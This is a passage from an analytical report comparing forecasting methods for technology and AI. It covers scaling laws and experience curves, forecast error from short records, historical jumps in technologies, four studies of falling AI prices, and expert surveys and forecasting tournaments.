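Both estimates use a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress for models of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many improvements work only at large scale. If so, part of the apparently steady progress depends on compute continuing to grow, and would slow if compute growth slowed.

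### Scaling laws and experience curves

The formula that Ho and colleagues adapted is a neural scaling law, which relates a model's errors to the resources used in training it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

loss = L₀ + u/Nʳ + v/Dʷ

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated r at about 0.34, so each doubling of the number of parameters removes about 21% of the loss caused by limited size, much as in an experience curve.

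To find a scaling law, researchers train many models with the same design and choose N and D for each. They can double the training text while keeping the number of parameters fixed, so they know which change reduced the loss. Wright could not run this kind of experiment with aircraft, because he could not compare factories that differed only in how many they had already built. Experience curves are instead fitted to historical data in which many things changed together, which was the basis of Nordhaus's objection.

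A scaling law also doesn't involve accumulated experience. Building the same aircraft again may make the next one cheaper, but training the same model again doesn't reduce its loss. Scaling laws don't include dates either, so a forecaster who wants to know how good models will be in 2030 must first predict how much compute and data developers will use, then work out what a given loss means for useful tasks. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons or other trend lines skip both steps, but they can't tell from the trend what would happen if the inputs changed.

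AI groups have little data with which to fit a true experience curve. It isn't obvious what would count as a unit of production, and developers rarely disclose the amount of computing they spend on experiments. Something close to Wright's law does appear in the theory that Whitfill and colleagues use. In its simplest case,

dA/dt = k·A¹⁻ᵝ·E

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, k is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Solving the equation makes A proportional to the total experimental compute used so far, raised to the power 1/β, once that total is large. Experiments take the place of aircraft, and the compute needed for a given performance falls by a fixed percentage each time their total doubles.

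### Forecasting from a short record

In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, forecasts based on fewer years of data have larger errors. The error variance is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon and m is the number of past yearly changes. For example, if two technologies have the same volatility but one has five past yearly changes and the other has 50, the factor for a forecast five years ahead is 5 + 25/5 = 10 for the short record and 5 + 25/50 = 5.5 for the long one. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 35% larger for the short record.

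| Years ahead | Factor with 5 yearly changes | Factor with 50 yearly changes | Extra standard error from the short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 35% |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 58% |
| 20 | 100 | 28 | 89% |

Testing more models each year would not remove this penalty, because the accuracy of the estimated drift depends on how many years the record covers. More frequent measurements do help estimate the volatility, which is hard to estimate from five yearly changes. Nobody knows whether AI's volatility resembles that of the 53 technologies Farmer and Lafond studied.

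The example also assumes that the true rate of progress never changes. That was roughly true of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, but METR's trend has steepened sharply. If a technology's rate of progress can change, forecasts based on old data may be wrong.

AI forecasting groups test their methods on held-back data, but seldom by hindcasting. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the data at a time and scored the predictions on the rest, which shows how well a curve describes unseen results from the same period. Kwa and colleagues came closer to a hindcast. They fitted a line to data from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. Because this was one backward forecast for one technology, it can't give the spread of errors that Farmer and Lafond obtained from thousands of them.

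### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Extending a straight line does not predict sudden jumps, so AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of other technologies, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a line or an exponential and calculated how many years of expected progress had happened at once.

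Ten events brought more than a century of progress and were clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend. They included the atomic bomb, the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Five more events brought clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Computer chess never got far ahead of its trend, and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet was only a few years ahead.

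About 32% of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps. Grace treats this as an upper bound, since people had suggested many of the cases because they seemed sudden. AI Impacts (2019) also says that its researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the sample is heavily skewed towards jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, uses a different list of 50 technologies. Its author counted 12 big jumps and guessed that a third of them would still qualify after closer study. That makes four in 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high.

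The results also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Similarly, an AI model that is far above an exponential trend may lie on a faster-growing curve.

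Some of the jumps had a simple cause that a forecaster could have spotted. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic, so ships held the record for the fastest crossing. When aircraft finally had the range, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A forecaster who tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have predicted this jump. Grace also noticed that 15 trends changed their growth rate sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

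### Arguments for a steeper or flatter line

Some people at Epoch AI have argued that extending trends makes forecasts of AI too cautious. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do a little, but he argues that most of the economic value will come from tasks it can't yet do at all. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do then didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, so nobody could have extended trends in those tasks. Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that language models of the time could affect and the share of them that would be worth automating. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate of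 the effect of a somewhat better language model, but not of the effect of AI a decade later.

His alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of compute is enough for any mental task people can do. By his figures, developers already have enough compute and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take more compute than the field has already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) but no more than 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. He treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 to 19 steps, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to account for uncertainty about the model, then says the true figure should be well above 10%.

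The calculation shows that a missing trend line doesn't imply a distant date. But its answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range, which nobody can check against past errors as they can with a price forecast. Erdil also picks predictions that turned out too low, except for Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, whose date hadn't yet arrived.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that the time horizon will grow more slowly if growth in compute slows. The horizon and the compute behind it both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, but developers can't keep multiplying their spending forever. In the researchers' model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon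 at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would if the simple trend continued.

The model is valid only if each proportional increase in compute has the same proportional effect on the horizon, regardless of the AI system's size. This was roughly true within the Llama and Qwen families, where a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation, although the largest systems fell a little below the line. More importantly, the model assumes that compute is what limits research on algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without additional hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but they did not include AI researchers, whose numbers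 could multiply.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions. By November the horizon's growth rate had roughly doubled, so it was no longer constant, and in this model compute growth would have had to double as well. METR also estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by shortening the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow progress later.

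Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the trend lines describe real work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, an extrapolation of METR's measure gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Part of the gap may arise because Naam's extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. Some of the tasks that staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses.

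METR's own results are consistent with Naam's on the level of ability. Models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The evidence on the rate of improvement is less clear. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends for their messier and tidier tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speed-up on three measures, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the extrapolations, but four months are too few to establish a trend.

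## Databases of technological performance, and four measurements of falling AI prices

Both research communities now have databases that collect the kind of scattered figures the National Materials Advisory Board described in 1971. Academic forecasters have the Performance Curve Database, Nagy's collection at the Santa Fe Institute, and AI forecasters have Epoch AI's records of models and their test results.

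### What the Performance Curve Database contains

Each record in the Performance Curve Database covers a single technology. It gives the unit cost for each year and usually the amount produced, so a forecaster can fit either Moore's law or Wright's law to it. Nagy argued in the abstract of a talk at Oxford that company strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies depend on accurate forecasts of this kind, in fields such as semiconductors, aviation and renewable energy.

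Most readers will find the data on Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends. Its *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond started with, which run from 1929 to 2013. The compilers took most of them from ten earlier studies or got them directly from other researchers. The solar prices come from market-research firms, and the nuclear costs from two studies published in 2007 and 2009. The DNA sequencing series gives the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome in a single month of each year, usually October, adjusted for US inflation. Some series therefore record costs and others record market prices, which can fall just because sellers accept a smaller profit.

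The units also vary, and Our World in Data chose them to suit the chart, so whether one line lies above another is meaningless. The slopes can still be compared, because a fall of 0.1 log points a year is the same percentage for milk as for transistors.

Chemicals are the largest group in the database. Energy technologies and computer hardware are also well represented, but there is no software. Since many of the chemical series end around 1972, any average over the whole database depends heavily on how factories made bulk chemicals in the decades after the Second World War.

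The database also favours technologies that succeeded. A technology needed about ten years of sales and a record of its prices to be included, so products abandoned after three years are missing. Researchers looking for experience curves also had a reason to choose products whose costs were falling. The database does include nuclear power, coal and maize, which did not get steadily cheaper, but people bought all three for decades. An average rate of improvement from these records is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a technology still in the laboratory.

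No series in this version goes beyond 2013. Adding the 13 years since then would take little effort for technologies still on sale, and researchers could use the new data to test the forecasts that Farmer and Lafond made from the existing data. Hindcasts can't fully replace that test, because the researchers who designed them already had the outcomes.

### What Epoch AI records

Epoch's main database has one record per AI model, listing its developer, publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data, training compute and chips. Epoch also keeps databases of AI companies and of opinion polls about AI use.

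When a developer discloses a language model's size and training data, anyone can calculate the training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads:

compute ≈ 6·N·D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

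When a developer keeps these figures secret, Epoch can start from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the other three numbers may be guesses, and their errors multiply. If all three are 1.5 times too high, the estimate is 3.4 times too high. Sevilla's wide margin of error for Gemini Ultra is therefore reasonable.

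Epoch's Benchmarking Hub records models' benchmark scores. For tests that Epoch ran itself, it also gives the number of tokens each model read and wrote, which readers can use to calculate what the test cost. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute, used 4,605 scores from the hub, covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks. Epoch produced 23% of these scores, 34% came from other organisations' leaderboards, 26% came from the models' own developers, and 17% had no stated source.

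A quarter of the data comes from developers, who benefit from high scores. Independent scores appear fairly reliable. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI compared 33 of Epoch's results on GPQA Diamond with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. The scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average, about what chance would produce, and neither organisation's scores were consistently higher.

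Epoch's data are also skewed towards successful models, because laboratories and leaderboards test the strongest models on the most benchmarks. In Zhu's estimates of capability, the typical standard error for the weakest fifth of models is more than twice that for the strongest fifth. A trend for the leading models is therefore based on better data than a trend for the whole market.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

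A tonne of a bulk chemical was the same product in 1970 as in 1955, so its price history needs no adjustment. AI developers sell access to their models by the token, but a million tokens from a 2026 model are a different product from a million GPT-3 tokens. To measure how fast AI prices fall, a researcher must therefore decide what to hold constant. Four recent studies held different things constant, and their estimates range from a fall of about 40% a year to a 900-fold fall.

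Cottier and colleagues fixed a benchmark score and looked for the cheapest model that reached it. Their 2025 analysis combined scores on six benchmarks with 36 list prices per million tokens. For each score, they went through the models in order of release and kept a model only if it was cheaper than every earlier one that scored at least as well. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the kept models' prices.

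GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it for 12 cents. The line fitted to the prices of the six models in the trend falls 40-fold a year. The drop from the first price to the last is only about 27-fold a year, but a difference of that size is not surprising with so few models.

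Across all benchmarks and scores, prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest rate comes from four models released over seven months in 2024. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation of that pace to a full year.

Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) included them by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. Their paper, *The Price of Progress*, is a preprint from MIT's FutureTech group that first appeared in November 2025. They multiplied token counts from Epoch's hub by the lowest prices they could find on archived Artificial Analysis pages from April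 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They also used a mathematics test and, with much less data, a software engineering test.

Their regression is

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·log[s/(1 − s)] + β₂·t

where s is the share of questions the model answers correctly and t is time in years. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs, so β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. In the main version they dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

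Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why costs fell. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. They divided the fall in open-weight model prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year that they attribute to better algorithms. This figure is for running models, and it is close to Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress in training them.

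The newest of these studies measures the cost per question. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a September report from Epoch, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A model can usually score higher if it has more tokens to think with, so each model has a curve of cost against score. Epoch overlaid these curves to find the lowest cost of reaching each score at each date, as explained in *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

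Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average, in the period soon after models first reached that score, when prices fall fastest. They estimate that prices initially fall 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

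### A price index for the whole market

Government statisticians usually want the average price change across a market, not just the change in the lowest price. Their simplest tool is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index.

The method works badly when improvement comes from new products. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a far better one goes on sale, also at $10. Buyers now get much more for their money, but no product has changed its price, so the index stays flat.

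A hedonic index deals with this by including quality in the calculation. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and joined them to a capability score that combines results from many benchmarks. The regression is

log p = α + β·θ + δₜ

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and α is a constant. The month effect δₜ shows how prices at a fixed level of capability have changed.

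From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year, so the whole decline in the hedonic index comes from the models getting better. Half of the hedonic index's decline happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and that index did not fall from January to July 2026.

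Zhu's first version, from August 2026, gave larger figures of 0.73 for the hedonic index and 0.10 for the matched-model index. It also covered August, using prices from live websites instead of archived pages, and nearly all the listings changed with the source. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so most of the apparent fall in August came from measuring different listings. The November revision ends in July and reports 0.51 for the hedonic index.

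The revision also withdraws a result on the cost per completed task. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and applied them to all earlier months. Those data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the cost per task, so they don't contradict Epoch's finding of a steep fall.

The table puts the four studies on one scale. A 13-fold yearly fall is ln 13, or about 2.56 log points.

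| Study | Period | What the researchers priced | Yearly fall, as a factor | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 2021–2025 | Cheapest tokens at a given score | 9 to 900 (median 50) | 2.2 to 6.8 (median 3.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023–2026 | Cheapest answer at a given score | 13 | 2.56 |
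| Zhu, hedonic | 2025–2026 | Tokens at a given capability | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Zhu, matched-model | 2025–2026 | Tokens from the same model | 1.07 | 0.07 |

### Why the rates differ

Emberson and Roodman's rate is about two log points a year higher than Zhu's hedonic rate. The studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributes to the gap. But comparisons within each study show how much a single choice can change the result.

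The rule of counting only the cheapest model may explain some of the difference. Zhu tested this by tracking the lowest price per token. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, it fell by 0.46 log points a year, slightly less than the index for the whole market. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84. In these data, the rule accounts for at most about a third of a log point, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger effect. When they included models that were off the price frontier, the yearly decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. If that means 5-fold instead of 10-fold, the difference is 0.7 log points.

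The level of performance matters much more. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a newly reached score falls by 4.3 log points a year and the cost of a two-year-old score by about 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores and found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. On the log scale those rates are 3.4 and 0.5, so a researcher who studied only weak models would get about the same answer as Zhu. Studies that follow new records will therefore find a steeper fall than studies that average over hundreds of ordinary models.

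Zhu's index gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one, which probably lowers the measured rate of price decline. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a simpler hedonic index fell by 1.94 log points a year. When Zhu weighted these models by the number of tokens people bought, the index fell by 3.07 log points a year. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, OpenRouter, but both figures are much closer to Epoch's than to Zhu's headline figure. The models that people use seem to have become cheaper for their quality much faster than the average listed model.

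The choice of benchmarks changes the estimated rate of price decline by about one log point. Emberson and Roodman found that prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. Prices may have fallen more slowly for buyers who want help with something other than mathematics.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, so that its score overstates its ability. Zhu looked for it in the ten older benchmarks that link early models to recent ones on the capability scale. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, which could be due to contamination or something else. Dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the price differences associated with differences in capability. The hedonic rate fell from 0.51 to 0.34. With two other ways of handling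 errors in the capability scores, it fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38.

Contamination could also affect the studies that use a fixed score. If a small, cheap model was trained on the test questions, it may reach that score when it otherwise would not, and the price of the score then appears to fall sharply. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but neither they nor Gundlach and colleagues estimate the size of the effect.

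Changes in token use could make the cost of an answer fall faster or slower than the price per token. If a new model costs half as much per token and needs a tenth as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls 20-fold while the price per token only halves. A study of token prices would miss most of that gain. In the earlier data, however, newer models tended to use more tokens. In the largest discrepancy that Cottier and colleagues found, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. Zhu's token data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, which is too few to show whether this pattern has changed since.

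The studies also cover different years, but it is hard to say what effect this has. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their rate is lower than that of Cottier and colleagues partly because they left out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But when Cottier and colleagues removed the data from before 2024, their median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give two other reasons, which are more convincing: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

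The right measure depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be cheap enough for a particular job needs the lowest cost of reaching the required performance, as Emberson and Roodman measured it. An economist adjusting a country's output for falling prices needs an index like Zhu's, preferably weighted by sales.

Neither measure tracks the price of using the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models grew and did more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. A company that always buys the newest model could therefore see its bills rise even as the price of any given level of performance falls.

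### Comparing AI with electricity, batteries, computing and DNA

Roodman and Bye compare the 13-fold fall with price falls in four earlier technologies. They report that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples must compare logarithmic rates, because dividing 13 by 18 gives less than one, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive. Epoch's multiples then imply the following rates.

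| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied log points a year | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

Lafond and colleagues report that solar module prices fell by 0.12 log points a year, which would rank solar modules just below batteries. AI's price has fallen about 21 times as fast as solar module prices.

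The summary gives the multiples but not the historical series behind them, though Epoch has published the data and code. The choice matters because each technology has several series. A computing series can track the price of a chip, an operation or a whole machine, and a battery series can track the price of cells or finished packs.

The usual units for the older technologies are physical: a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a kilowatt-hour of battery storage, an arithmetic operation, a genome. These units stay the same from one decade to the next. A benchmark score is a weaker unit because developers can raise it by training towards the test, which they can't do with a physical measure such as battery storage. Of the four older technologies, DNA sequencing is probably the closest match to AI, since reading one genome is a complete task, much like answering one exam question.

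The periods differ even more than the units. Epoch's detailed AI data cover about three years, with rougher evidence back to late 2021, while the electricity series covers a century. Averaging over a long period hides short bursts of progress, such as the years around 2008, when a new generation of machines replaced the old method of DNA sequencing and its cost fell fastest. It would be fairer to compare AI's three years with the three years when each older technology improved fastest.

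In Epoch's results, the rate also depends on how long ago AI first reached a given score. The cost of reaching a two-year-old score falls by about 1.5 log points a year, which is still 2.4 times the rate for DNA sequencing and 3.6 times the rate for computing. The range that Gundlach and colleagues found, 1.6 to 2.3, is also well above both. Zhu's rate of 0.51 is below the implied rate for DNA sequencing and only slightly above the one for computing. AI has therefore been getting cheaper faster than all four technologies if the measure is the lowest cost of a fixed score, but perhaps not if it is the price of the average listing.

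Prices may also have fallen faster than the cost of providing AI. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss to an extent the older industries never could, and suggested adding those losses to the price. Cottier and colleagues considered whether profit margins had shrunk but found no clear evidence of it. Prices for open-weight models provide a partial check, because the many companies that run these models have less reason to sell below cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that these prices fell only slightly more slowly than prices for closed models, which suggests that most of the decline up to November 2025 came from technical progress.

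## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments in both fields

A technology that has never been sold has no price history to extrapolate, so forecasters ask specialists what they expect. Two recurring problems are that experts influence one another and are usually overconfident.

### Delphi and expert elicitation

RAND's Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1950s, is meant to keep social pressure from influencing experts' answers. A coordinator sends the same questionnaire to every member of a panel, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons of people outside that range. Members can revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Because answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a senior colleague or defend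 an earlier position in public. But people may still move towards the median just to fit in, so a narrow final range doesn't prove that the panel has learned anything.

Energy researchers often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. They ask each expert for several percentiles of a future cost. An expert might think there is a 5% chance that a solar panel will cost less than 10 cents per watt in 2035, a 50% chance that it will cost less than 20 cents, and a 5% chance that it will cost more than 40 cents. The gap between the lowest and highest numbers shows how unsure the expert is. Experts can draw on knowledge that hasn't reached any dataset, as the Italian climate research centre CMCC points out in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

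### Experts against curves in energy

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from statistical models with actual costs in 2019. The researchers had both expert forecasts and cost records for six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water (listed by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, in *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). They used four statistical methods based on Wright's law or Moore's law, with only data from before each forecast. All the forecasts were for ten years ahead or less.

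Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The curve-based ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Overconfidence is a likely reason, since the experts' ranges were generally narrower in Meng and colleagues' comparison of 2030 cost forecasts for ten technologies.

The curves' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the two approaches were equally good and the six cases were unrelated, the curves would be closer in at least five cases about 11% of the time. The cases were in fact related, since the same climate policies affected several of them. The researchers warned against concluding that curves are better in most cases.

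For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and cost curves were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think this happened because new policies and market forces sped up progress across the energy sector, which neither past data nor expert opinion had captured. Wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be about half what respondents to a similar survey had predicted in 2015.

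### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do various things. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe its 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents who had published at two leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and covered six conferences and journals. In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the response rate at 15%. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

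The surveys have a single round and no discussion. For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three points, then average the curves. The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

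In 2022, the averaged forecast of surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047. The forecast had moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Half of the 2023 respondents named the years by which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and their combined answer put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their 50% point was 34 years away. A second version of the question asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The two dates should be close together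 because jobs consist of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart.

The effect of wording is larger than the 13-year shift, but it doesn't explain the shift, because both surveys used the same mix of wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The surveys are better evidence that researchers changed their forecasts than of any particular date.

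### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's methods come more directly from academic forecasting research. From 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a team in forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers predicted geopolitical events, and the organisers scored their predictions. The researchers called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. When Tetlock helped set up the institute, he brought the scoring rules, the practice of combining many people's forecasts, and some of the superforecasters. The institute also asks for percentiles, as energy researchers do, and questions the same people repeatedly, as Delphi studies do.

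The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease over four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Unlike in this tournament, members of a Delphi panel see a summary but don't debate.

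By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had given the following probabilities to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
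| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no clear evidence that it did better than the trend rule.

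*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newer project, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people from the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see when individuals change their minds, which they can't do with the AI Impacts surveys.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when AI would outperform a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed and, if so, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050, though newspapers could easily report it as an even chance. In *Introducing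 LEAP*, the institute itself wrote that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, then reworded this after a reader objected that it misreported the answers.

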